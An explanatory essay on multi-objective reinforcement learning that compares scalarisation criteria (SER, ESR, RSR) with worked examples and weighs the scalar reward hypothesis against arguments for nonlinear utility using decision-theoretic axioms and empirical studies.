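# Nonlinear Utility in Multi-Objective Sequential Decisions and the Critique of Scalar Reward by Vamplew and Colleagues

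## Decisions with several objectives: the basic concepts

Multi-objective sequential decision-making is the study of how an agent should act over a series of steps when it has several competing goals. It is part of both automated planning and reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Running a dam is a standard example. The operators want to generate electricity, supply water to the farms downstream in summer, and keep the lake low enough not to flood the towns on its shore. Storing water for the farms raises the risk of a flood, but releasing it early leaves less for the summer.

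*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers usually handle such a problem. They put a number on each kind of event (a large penalty for a flood, a bonus for each unit of power), add the numbers into one score, and let a program maximise it. If the resulting behaviour looks wrong, they change the numbers and try again. Peter Vamplew, a computer scientist at Federation University Australia, is one critic of this practice. Much of the disagreement is about when in the calculation to merge the objectives into one number.

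### Markov decision processes

The standard model of step-by-step decisions with a single goal is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the process is in some state, which for the dam could be the water level and the time of year. The agent chooses an action, such as how far to open the gates, and receives a reward, which is a single number. The next state depends partly on chance, such as rainfall, and the model specifies the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on how the process reached that state.

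A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic policy fixes the odds and leaves the choice to a draw. One pass through the process from start to finish is a run, or episode. The return, G, is the total reward that the agent collects in one run:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward of the first step, r₂ that of the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) determines how much less a delayed reward counts. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps late counts as 8.1. For runs of fixed length, modellers often leave out discounting and add up the rewards.

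Because the rain varies, the same policy earns different returns on different runs. Its expected return, written E[G], is the average of the possible returns, weighted by their probabilities. The average return over a very large number of runs approaches this number. Researchers call the expected return the value of the policy, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) describes two convenient properties of problems with a single objective. First, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Second, because the return is a sum, rewards already received don't affect which continuation is best, since they add the same constant to every one. The usual algorithms depend on this when they calculate the value of a state as the next reward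 plus the discounted value of the next state, a relation known as the Bellman equation.

### Rewards with several components

A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) differs from the single-objective model only in that each step gives a reward vector, a list with one number per objective. For the dam, the objectives might be power, irrigation and flood safety, with flood damage entered as a negative number so that more is always better. Adding up each entry separately over a run gives the return vector, and the expected return vector is the value of the policy.

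Any two single numbers can be put in order, but two vectors often cannot. Suppose three ways of running the dam have the values (9, 2), (5, 5) and (4, 4), counting only power and irrigation. The policy worth (5, 5) is better than the one worth (4, 4) on both counts, so nobody who wants power and irrigation has a reason to choose (4, 4). This relation is Pareto dominance, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A value vector V dominates another, V′, when

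Vᵢ ≥ V′ᵢ for every objective i, and Vⱼ > V′ⱼ for at least one objective j.

Neither (9, 2) nor (5, 5) dominates the other, because each is better on one objective. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Here it contains (9, 2) and (5, 5).

Choosing between those two requires knowing the preferences of the user, who may be a person, a company or a town council. A utility function u represents these preferences by mapping each vector to a single number that measures how good the vector is for that user. Most researchers assume only that u is monotonically increasing, meaning that getting more of one objective and no less of the others never makes the user worse off. Roijers and colleagues consider this a minimal requirement and find it hard to think of an exception that does not rest on an odd notion of reward.

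The simplest utility function is a weighted sum, and its use to merge the objectives is linear scalarisation:

u(v) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights w are positive and by convention sum to 1. The survey's example is a mine that yields several minerals. If the owner sells everything at market prices, the prices are the weights and the sum is the revenue. Each weight works as a fixed exchange rate, so an extra kilo of copper is worth the same whether the mine has produced one kilo or a thousand. With equal weights, the dam policy worth (9, 2) scores 5.5 and beats (5, 5), which scores 5. Shift the weights to 0.3 for power and 0.7 for irrigation and the order flips, 4.1 against 5. (On some Pareto fronts there are also policies that no choice of weights will put on top.)

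Every other utility function is nonlinear. One that recurs in the literature takes the smaller of two amounts, which suits goods that are useless without each other. It assigns (9, 2) a utility of 2 and (5, 5) a utility of 5. Another assigns utility only when each objective reaches some minimum level.

### Where the utility function goes

If a decision had one step and a guaranteed outcome, u could be applied in only one place. But a run has many steps and its outcome varies, so the user's utility may apply to the average over many runs, to each run separately, or to each step. These three possibilities have cumbersome names but differ only in the order of the operations.

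**Scalarised expected returns (SER)** averages the return vectors over runs and applies u to the average:

SER = u(E[G])

SER suits a user who runs the same policy many times and cares about the overall result. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter whose employer is relaxed about starting times. Arriving late on Tuesday does no harm if the commuter is early on Thursday, so only the average over many journeys matters. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that processes large numbers of videos a day on its servers and looks at average power use, throughput and delay. Most multi-objective research has used SER.

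**Expected scalarised returns (ESR)** applies u to the return vector of each run and then averages the results:

ESR = E[u(G)]

The usual example is a patient choosing a treatment. The patient goes through it once, so a good average cure rate and average side effects are no comfort if this patient gets the side effects without the cure. The commuter also moves into this category if a stricter employer fines every late arrival. The 2013 survey named ESR as an alternative and described it as the better fit for many real problems, but reported no known work on MOMDPs that had used it.

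**Returns of scalarised rewards (RSR)** applies u to the reward vector of every single step and adds up the results:

RSR = E[u(r₁) + γu(r₂) + γ²u(r₃) + …]

Mertens and colleagues illustrate RSR with a car that collides with objects. The risk of injury grows faster than the force of the impact, so the risk must be assessed for each collision and then summed. Adding up the forces first would wrongly equate many gentle bumps with one violent crash. RSR is also practical because u(r₁), u(r₂) and so on are single numbers, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP to which every standard method applies.

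For a weighted sum the distinction disappears. Writing w·r for the weighted sum of a vector r,

E[w·r₁ + γ(w·r₂) + γ²(w·r₃) + …] = E[w·G] = w·E[G]

where the expressions from left to right are RSR, ESR and SER. Fixed weights can move in and out of sums and averages without changing the total. Someone with a linear utility function therefore never has to ask which criterion applies, and this may be why the question stayed in the background for so long.

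Someone with a nonlinear utility function has to choose between SER and ESR, and the choice depends partly on what the modeller counts as a run. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, consider a power station under two kinds of pollution rule. They recommend SER if the city caps emissions over the year, because good days can offset bad ones, and ESR if it fines the station for each day above a limit. These recommendations treat each day as a run. If a run were a year, the annual cap would also call for ESR, because the station must meet it every year, not just on average across years.

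### Three policies and three winners

A small example shows how much the criteria can differ. It simplifies a problem from *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return* (Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2018), in which someone has to gather fish and firewood for a feast. Each basket of fish takes one bundle of wood to cook, so the number of meals is the smaller of the two amounts: u(fish, wood) = min(fish, wood). A run is a day with two steps, morning and afternoon, and there is no discounting.

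Under policy A the gatherer tosses a fair coin and spends the whole day either at the river, for (10, 0), or in the woods, for (0, 10). Under policy B the gatherer stays at a spot with a little fish and a little wood, and collects (1.5, 1.5) in the morning and again in the afternoon. Under policy C the gatherer fishes in the morning for (4, 0) and cuts wood in the afternoon for (0, 4).

| Policy | Return vector of a run | Average return vector | SER | ESR | RSR |
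|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (5, 5) | **5** | 0 | 0 |
| B | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | **3** |
| C | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | **4** | 0 |

Under SER, A ranks first because its average day yields five baskets and five bundles, for a utility of min(5, 5) = 5. Under ESR, A scores 0 because one of the two amounts is zero on every actual day, and C ranks first with 4. Under RSR, C also scores 0 because it yields no wood in the morning and no fish in the afternoon. Only B yields both at every step, so it ranks first with 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.

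Each of these verdicts is correct under a different assumption about how long the fish and wood keep. If both keep indefinitely, the gatherer can store today's surplus for a day when the coin falls the other way, and A yields the most meals in the long run. If the fish spoils overnight and any leftover wood gets damp, nothing carries over to the next day and C is best. If nothing keeps even until the afternoon, B is the only policy that provides any meals.

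A takes a fairly long time to approach its SER score of 5. Averaged over the coin tosses, A with perfect storage yields 2.5 meals a day over two days, and it does not overtake C's steady 4 until the sixteenth day. After a hundred days, the average is about 4.6. It approaches 5 but never quite reaches it, which is why Mertens and colleagues attach the condition to SER that there must be enough time for the expected returns to materialise.

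In the example, A's average returns of (5, 5) dominate C's (4, 4) and B's (3, 3), so the Pareto front as defined above contains only A. A method that keeps only the front would discard C, the best policy for anyone whose fish spoils overnight. Rodriguez-Soto (2026) explains in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that for such users one has to compare the whole probability distributions of the returns, because the averages leave out what matters. A weighted sum would not favour C either, since under any weights that sum to 1, all three criteria give A 5 points, C 4 and B 3.

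Whether ESR favours or avoids risk depends on the curvature of u. ESR is more cautious than SER when u is the minimum, which penalises unbalanced outcomes, but not in general. Hayes and colleagues compare two lotteries using the utility function u(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂², which rewards extremes. The first lottery gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The second gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) otherwise. SER ranks the first lottery higher, 18 to about 12, while ESR ranks the second higher, 19.4 to 19, because the rare 10 contributes 100 when squared.

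Real problems may require more than one criterion at once. Mertens and colleagues simulate a firm that assigns three workers of unequal skill to three tasks with toxic exposure over a 30-day month. A worker's daily dose is the toxicity of the task, reduced in proportion to skill, plus some noise. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a month. The program trained under RSR, which accounts only for single days, tended to leave workers on the tasks that matched their skill. This keeps everyone below 25 on a typical day, but the most skilled worker, always on the most toxic task, takes in about 17.5 a day, or roughly 525 over the month. The program trained under ESR rotated the workers and kept all three near 400 for the month, but some days exceeded the daily limit. The program trained under SER protected the two more skilled workers and let the least skilled one take the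 excess.

The simulation is a weaker demonstration than the arithmetic of A, B and C. It used three random seeds and a different learning algorithm for each criterion, so some of the contrast may come from the algorithms. Its authors present it as a proof of concept. Its more useful point is that a responsible employer would care about the day, the month and the long-term average at once, which none of the three formulas allows.

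David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in 2021 that maximising a single scalar reward is enough to produce intelligence, and that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Their view is close to Sutton's older reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one reward signal. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply that a weighted sum may not capture what the user wants and that the reward should stay a vector. Critics of scalar reward can accept that a user's utility is one number, as Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues do in *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, so the dispute is over whether the objectives can and should be reduced to that number before the agent learns.

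## The case for a single scalar reward

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published the reward hypothesis on his website in 2004. It treats "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of one number, the reward. The hypothesis is about how to write goals down, and it leaves open what the number should be, who supplies it and how an agent could learn to maximise it.

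In his lecture slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton lists the usual complaints about scalar reward: people want to raise a family or save the planet, and a single number from outside the mind seems a demeaning summary of that. He answered them in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson. Someone may want money, a big car, a good house and close relationships, but Sutton regards these as strategies for getting one thing, reward. They conflict because of how the world is, since the money for the car can't also pay for the house. People trade home life for work life all the time, even though they protest that the two are incomparable, and Sutton thinks they are good at it. Asked whether reward might need several dimensions, he answered "maybe, but maybe not", and he called the single number his null hypothesis.

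"Reward is enough", a 2021 article by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, makes the bolder claim that intelligence itself, including perception, language and social skills, could come from maximising reward. They reason that achieving even a simple goal in a complicated world takes many abilities. Sutton's example in the interview was AlphaZero, a program for chess and Go whose only reward is the result of the game. From that one signal it learned to evaluate features such as control of the king's side. One can accept either claim without the other, because a reward that produces intelligence could still poorly represent what a particular user wants.

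Silver and his co-authors discuss multiple objectives in two passages of the article, and Vamplew and colleagues quote both in order to dispute them. The first says that a scalar reward can represent weighted objectives, different trade-offs over time, and both risk-seeking and risk-averse utilities. The second says that researchers often treat multi-objective learning and risk-sensitive learning as separate problems. Silver and his co-authors would rather work on the general problem of maximising cumulative reward, because a method that solves it also solves the special cases, while a method for one special case rarely transfers to others. Vamplew and colleagues reply that vectors are the general case, since a scalar is a vector with one entry. The claim about weighted objectives is simple arithmetic, but the claim about risk is less obvious and depends on a theory of utility from the 1940s,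 which also provides the best argument for the reward hypothesis.

### A reward function that learns

Silver and Sutton (2025) have since given the position a more flexible form in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which argues that agents should learn from the measurable consequences of their actions, not from human raters' opinions of those actions. A reward could draw on exam results, heart rate, energy consumption, profit and many other signals. They repeat that pursuing one such signal effectively enough may be sufficient for broadly capable intelligence. But they grant that a single signal does not seem to suit a general-purpose assistant, which must serve whatever goal its user has.

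They propose making the reward function itself a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a scalar. This scalar might combine heart rate, sleep and step count for a user who wants to get fitter, or be the exam results for a user learning Spanish. The network is retrained using the user's reports of satisfaction. This creates two nested optimisations, in which the agent maximises the current reward and an outer process adjusts that reward to improve the user's feedback.

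This scheme is harder to criticize than a fixed weighted sum because a neural network can also represent curved functions, so the user's exchange rate between sleep and exercise can change with how much of each the user already gets. Silver and Sutton only sketch the scheme. They don't discuss whether the curved function should apply to each step, each run or the average over runs, and they concede that nothing guarantees perfect alignment with the user's wishes.

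### Four axioms about gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions, or axioms, under which a person's choices amount to maximising the expected value of a single number. The axioms concern preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For the operators of the dam, an outcome could be a whole season.

Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the operators either prefer one or are indifferent between them. This excludes anyone who finds two values, such as justice and mercy, incomparable.

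Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, so their preferences cannot form a cycle.

The independence axiom concerns mixtures. For any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p above zero,

A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C.

Suppose a storm might hit next week and ruin every plan for the dam equally. The chance of the storm should not affect which of two plans is better, because the choice only matters if the storm doesn't come. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, make the same point with a tossed coin that is still covered. If it shows heads, the decision makes no difference, and if it shows tails, the better lottery is still better.

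A user who applies a nonlinear utility function to averages will generally break the independence axiom. For the gatherer who needs equal amounts of fish and firewood, a day that brings only fish and a day that brings only wood are equally useless. Independence therefore implies that a coin toss between them is no better than a certain day of only fish, but SER assigns the toss a utility of 5 and the fish day 0. A defender of the axiom can reply that the gatherer has defined outcomes over too short a period. If fish and wood keep from one day to the next, the gatherer should compare whole-year harvests, and preferences between lotteries over years can satisfy independence.

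Continuity means that every intermediate outcome has a break-even point. Suppose the operators prefer a season of high power output to one of modest output, and prefer either to a flood. Then there must be some risk of flood at which they are indifferent between a certain modest season and a gamble that ends in either high output or a flood. This rules out absolute priorities, because operators who would not accept the slightest extra risk of flood for any amount of power have no break-even point.

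Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher expected U. The preferences determine U except for its zero and unit, which can be chosen freely, as with a temperature scale. One construction assigns 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. An outcome in between has utility p if the person is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

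Suppose a power company's best season yields 100 units and its worst yields none, and the company would give up a guaranteed 50 units only for at least an 80 per cent chance of 100. If U(0) is 0 and U(100) is 1, then U(50) is 0.8 rather than 0.5. The scalar U therefore reflects the company's attitude to risk, and a program that maximises expected U will be exactly as cautious as the company.

### From whole runs to single steps

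The utility U is defined over complete outcomes, which for an agent are entire histories of observations and actions. The reward hypothesis also requires a numerical reward at each step, with the rewards adding up to U. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) examine the conditions under which U can be broken down this way.

One answer needs no further assumptions. At each step, pay the agent the change in utility that the step brings about:

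r = U(history including this step) − U(history before this step)

If the empty history has utility 0, these changes add up to the utility of the whole run. The gatherer who fishes in the morning and cuts wood in the afternoon earns 0 for the fishing and 4 for the wood, because four meals are possible only after the wood is cut. But the wood is worth 4 only because of the morning's fish. This kind of reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, so an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

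For a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take a step t and two possible continuations, A and B. Putting t in front of both may shrink the difference between them, but only by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends on the step and not on the continuations:

U(t, then A) − U(t, then B) = γ(t) × [U(A) − U(B)]

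They state the axiom as an indifference between lotteries, without assuming that U exists. When γ(t) = 1, the axiom means that someone who faces A or B on the toss of a fair coin, and has to put the extra step t in front of one of them, doesn't mind which one.

The rest of the argument is short. Let B be the empty continuation, with utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone. The equation becomes

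U(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)U(A)

This has the form of the Bellman equation, and applying it step by step turns the utility of any history into a discounted sum of rewards. By the Markov Reward Theorem, preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward and a discount factor for which the expected discounted sum of rewards ranks all lotteries over histories in the same order as the preferences. The discount factor may vary from step to step, and the reward is unique up to its unit of measurement. Bowling and colleagues have published a formalisation in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject one of the axioms or the way Bowling and colleagues translate goals into preferences.

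The fifth axiom excludes goals for which the past changes the ranking of the options ahead. For the gatherer under ESR, an afternoon of fishing and an afternoon of cutting wood are each worth 0 alone, so the axiom requires them to be equally good after a morning of fishing. But after that morning, cutting wood makes four meals possible and more fishing makes none. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar case from earlier work, in which a policy is acceptable only if it takes different actions in two states. They also show that maximising one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit can violate independence and continuity. Their set-up adds a restriction that is not among the axioms, because it compares policies only by the histories they produce. A user's preferences therefore can't depend on what the agent would have done in a situation that never arises.

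When someone's preferences satisfy all five axioms, an algorithm by Bowling and colleagues can compute the reward from them. It sorts one-step and two-step outcomes by preference, finds the break-even probabilities by binary search, and calculates the rewards and discount factors from those probabilities. The theorem also covers the more common case in which a designer has the preferences and a separate agent does the learning.

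People often violate the axioms, as experiments by psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it. That distinction is fair, but their algorithm builds the reward from comparisons between options, and many of the inconsistencies in those experiments appeared when people made such comparisons.

### Harsanyi's theorem

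The axioms show that a user who can already rank all the outcomes has a single utility, but not how that utility relates to separate objectives such as power, irrigation and flood safety. The economist John Harsanyi answered the corresponding question about people in a society in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He gave an argument for adding up people's welfare, which earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had taken for granted, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

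Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the theorem to objectives. Suppose that the ranking by each objective satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and so does the overall ranking. Suppose also that whenever every objective is indifferent between two lotteries, the overall ranking is indifferent too, a condition called Pareto indifference. Then the overall utility is

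U = c + w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of the objectives, c is a constant, and the weights are the same in every state and for every policy.

Pareto indifference means that the overall utility depends only on the utilities of the objectives, so it is some function f of U₁ to Uₙ. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages each objective's utility, and by the axioms it also averages the overall utility. The value of f halfway between two points is therefore the average of its values at those points, and any other mixture gives the corresponding weighted average. Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property. These conditions allow negative weights, which Pitis accepts so that the overall ranking can go against, for example, the preferences of a sociopath. Making the weights positive requires the further condition that the overall ranking favours whatever every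 objective favours.

Harsanyi's theorem does not justify fixed weights on raw returns, because the sum is over utilities, and each utility may be a nonlinear function of the underlying quantity. Suppose the utilities of power and irrigation are the square roots of their amounts, and take (9, 2) and (5, 5) as certain outcomes. Equal weights on the raw amounts favour (9, 2), but equal weights on the utilities favour (5, 5), by 2.24 to 2.21. An engineer who puts fixed weights on megawatt-hours and cubic metres also assumes that every utility is linear, an assumption the theorem does not support.

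Even a sum of curved utilities can't represent the number of meals the gatherer gets if one objective is fish, the other is wood, and each meal needs both. A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) and a toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0) both give an even chance of ten baskets of fish or none, and the same for bundles of wood, so the two tosses are equally good on each objective. But the first never yields a meal, while the second yields ten meals half the time. The gatherer prefers the second, and so has to reject Pareto indifference, the principle that two options equally good on every objective are equally good overall.

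Sutton's answer to Hanson fits this case well. The gatherer's only goal is meals, and fish and wood are means to it, so the mistake was to list them as objectives. At the dam, the interests of the farmers and the townspeople each matter for their own sake, and Pareto indifference is easier to accept there. However, the economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a fair decision-maker may care how chances are spread among people, and independence rules out that concern.

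Harsanyi's sum also requires all the objectives to be evaluated with the same probabilities, which is a restriction when they represent people who disagree about the facts. The sum combines the values of whole courses of action, not rewards at single steps. Pitis proves that objectives can be combined into a Markov reward if they share a discount factor, but generally not if their discount factors differ.

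### The practical case

A researcher can doubt several of these axioms and still prefer to work with a single number. Working with a single number is so well established that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the reward hypothesis among the dogmas that have shaped the field.

A scalar reward is appealing partly because it allows simple algorithms, in which the agent needs no record of how it reached the current state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that this simplicity comes from the user's preferences rather than from any particular algorithm. If the past doesn't affect how the user ranks possible futures, and the environment is Markov, then an optimal policy can ignore the past too.

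The theory of scalar rewards is also more mature, particularly when there are several agents. A game with a finite number of strategies and scalar payoffs always has a Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies, possibly random ones, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a game with vector payoffs may not have an equilibrium, and they use this to argue that multi-objective problems are fundamentally different. It is also a reason for engineers with limited time to avoid such problems.

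Scalar methods also have a long record of success. Silver and Sutton list programs that learned to match or beat people at backgammon, Go, chess, poker and StarCraft II, along with one that manages the cooling of data centres. Most of these are games with a score or a winner, and Silver and Sutton call them closed problems with precisely defined rewards, unlike the many ill-defined rewards of the real world. The list is good evidence that scalar methods scale up, but it contains little about how they handle conflicting objectives.

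Finally, a single number is easy to check. A developer can rank any two policies by their average return, follow training on one curve, and inspect one reward function if the agent misbehaves. With a reward vector, a week of training may improve power output but reduce irrigation, and the developer can't tell whether that is progress without a utility function. With a scalar reward, someone must settle that trade-off before training starts.

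## The case that a user's utility is nonlinear

A weighted sum fixes one exchange rate between two objectives for every situation. If the operators of a dam weight a unit of irrigation water at twice a unit of power, they will give up two units of power for one of water whether the fields are parched or already soaked. Few farmers would agree with that trade when the fields are soaked. Under a nonlinear utility function, the exchange rate can vary when utility is curved in one objective, when objectives interact, or when there is a threshold. These cases need separate treatment because they cause different problems for a learning agent.

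### Curves, interactions and thresholds

A curve within one objective means that successive units are worth different amounts. The first water to reach a dry field saves the crop, and later water adds little. A common formula takes the logarithm of each amount:

u(x, y) = w₁ log x + w₂ log y

An extra unit of x is then worth roughly w₁/x, so it is worth ten times as much to someone who has 10 units as to someone who has 100. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) uses the logarithm for diminishing returns and the exponential function for cases where gains matter most to those who already have a lot. Under ESR, a logarithmic utility also makes the user cautious. An even chance of 10 or 90 units averages 50, but the user values it only as much as a certain 30, the square root of 10 × 90.

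An interaction means that the value of one objective depends on the level of another. The gatherer's fish and firewood are an extreme case, since neither is worth anything alone. A milder one is

u(x, y) = 0.3x + 0.3y + 0.4xy

where x and y run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). For a clinic, x might be staffing and y equipment. Raising staffing from worst to best adds 0.3 if the equipment is useless and 0.7 if it is excellent. Ratios are another kind of interaction. A delivery firm that wants many parcels per litre of fuel can't say what a litre is worth without knowing how many parcels it has delivered.

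A threshold makes utility jump at some level. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a user who needs a minimum amount of every objective. If only x has a minimum, T, and P is the penalty for missing it, the formula is

u(x, y) = y if x ≥ T, and y − P otherwise.

Under strict priority, (x, y) is better than (x′, y′) whenever x is larger than x′, and y only breaks ties. This ordering violates the continuity axiom, so no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function can represent it. Such a function can represent thresholds with a finite penalty.

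When the objectives are the interests of different people, fairness can call for a nonlinear utility function. A sum with equal weights rates (9, 1) above (4, 4), by 10 to 8. The minimum and the product both rate (4, 4) higher, by 4 to 1 and 16 to 9. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) bases its measure on the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which moving some reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it narrows the gap between them. Its formula, the generalised Gini function, sorts people from worst-off to best-off and gives the largest weight to the worst-off.

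Their example gives a weight of 0.8 to the user with less and 0.2 to the user with more. An agent has already earned (10, 0) for two users and can now add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). If it looks only at the new rewards, it will choose (5, 5), which scores 5, over (0, 10), which scores 2. But adding (0, 10) gives the better total, because (10, 10) scores 10 and (15, 5) scores 7. A fair agent therefore has to know what each user has already received.

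### How to detect an interaction

Choices between certain outcomes can't always show whether two objectives interact in a user's utility or each contributes through its own curve. The product xy looks like an interaction, but its logarithm, log x + log y, is the sum of two separate curves and ranks all certain outcomes with positive x and y in the same order. Choices between gambles can distinguish the two formulas. A coin toss between (1, 1) and (9, 9) has an average product of 41, while a toss between (1, 9) and (9, 1) has an average product of 9. The average sum of logarithms is log 9 for both tosses, so a user with that utility would be indifferent between them, while a user whose utility is the product would prefer the first.

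In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, the decision analysts Keeney and Raiffa built multiattribute utility theory, a general method based on questions of this kind. It assumes the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and identifies further conditions that simplify the utility function u. An analyst checks these conditions by asking the user about a few simple gambles, and the answers determine the form of u before the analyst estimates it.

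One condition is utility independence. Power is utility independent of irrigation if the operators' preferences between gambles on power, with irrigation held fixed, are the same whatever the fixed level is. Suppose they would swap an even chance of the best or worst power output for a certain 40 units in a dry year. If power is utility independent, they would accept the same 40 units in a wet year. The condition can hold in one direction only. When it holds in both, as Panchal, in *Module 07 Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, explains in lecture slides on the book, the utility function must have the form

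u(x, y) = k₁u₁(x) + k₂u₂(y) + k₁₂u₁(x)u₂(y)

Here u₁ and u₂ are curves for the single objectives, each running from 0 to 1. The constant k₁ is the utility of the best x with the worst y, k₂ is the reverse, and k₁₂ = 1 − k₁ − k₂. If k₁₂ is not zero, one can rewrite the formula with k = k₁₂/(k₁k₂) as

1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂)

which is why analysts call it multiplicative. If k₁₂ is zero, only a sum of curves is left.

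The sum requires a stricter condition, additive independence. For all levels x and x′ of one objective and y and y′ of the other, the user must be indifferent between a 50-50 gamble on (x, y) or (x′, y′) and a 50-50 gamble on (x, y′) or (x′, y). Both gambles offer the same chances on each objective and differ only in which levels occur together. The utility function is additive exactly when this condition holds.

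The clinic's function, 0.3x + 0.3y + 0.4xy, satisfies utility independence but fails this test. An even gamble between both-best and both-worst is worth

0.5 × u(1, 1) + 0.5 × u(0, 0) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

and an even gamble between best-worst and worst-best is worth

0.5 × u(1, 0) + 0.5 × u(0, 1) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3

An additive function would rate them equal, whatever its weights and however curved its parts. The clinic prefers the all-or-nothing gamble because staff and equipment are complements. With 0.7x + 0.7y − 0.4xy the preference reverses, 0.5 against 0.7, and the objectives are substitutes, like two pumps of which either can almost keep a mine dry alone. (Harsanyi's theorem yields a sum because its condition of Pareto indifference makes the two gambles equally good.)

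With three or more objectives, the number of possible interactions grows quickly, but two conditions keep the formula manageable. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, requires that one objective be utility independent of all the others, and that the trade-off between it and each other objective not depend on the levels of the rest. The function is then either additive or multiplicative, and the user needs to supply only one curve and one constant per objective. The constant for an objective is the utility of having it at its best and everything else at its worst. If the constants add up to 1, the function is additive. The objectives are complements if the sum is smaller and substitutes if it is larger.

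Keeney tried this on a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had no scientific training. Ordering too little caused shortages, and ordering too much left blood unused past its 21-day legal limit. Her answers satisfied utility independence in both directions, and Keeney derived a function that seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well.

### What people's choices show

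Measurements of how people value health give clear evidence against an additive utility function. For *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions* (2020), Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues had interviewers question 1,043 people in Japan about states of health described by eight attributes, including vision, hearing, pain and emotion. Each attribute has a constant that measures the loss in utility when that attribute is at its worst and the others are perfect. The constants ranged from 0.46 to 0.63 and added up to 4.50, whereas in an additive function they would add up to 1.

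On the resulting scale, perfect health is 1 and death is 0. The worst level of vision alone lowers utility by 0.58, to 0.42, and the worst level of hearing alone lowers it by 0.46, to 0.54. Adding the losses would put someone with both conditions at −0.04, which is worse than death, while the multiplicative formula gives about 0.22. Noto and colleagues chose that formula in advance and did not test the independence conditions behind it. They did compare its predictions for 53 health states with a separate group's answers, and the agreement was fairly good, with an intraclass correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect.

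von Winterfeldt (1976), in *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences*, tested additive independence directly, with even-chance gambles for bundles of gasoline and ground beef. People tended to prefer gambles with balanced bundles to gambles with extreme ones, even when every single amount had the same chance in both. A coin toss for either gasoline or beef, for example, would appeal to them more than a toss for both or nothing. This is the opposite of the gatherer's preference, so interactions between objectives can go either way. The data were not clean, because the participants also tended to favour any gamble that they had earlier matched to a standard, which violates all the models he considered.

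His review of earlier experiments also contains the best evidence for keeping the sum. Additive models predicted people's overall judgements well even when those judgements failed the tests of additivity. For choices without risk, the correlations were usually above 0.8 and often above 0.9. This happens because, as Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had explained in 1974, a sum approximates almost any preference if more of each objective is always better and the judgements contain some error.

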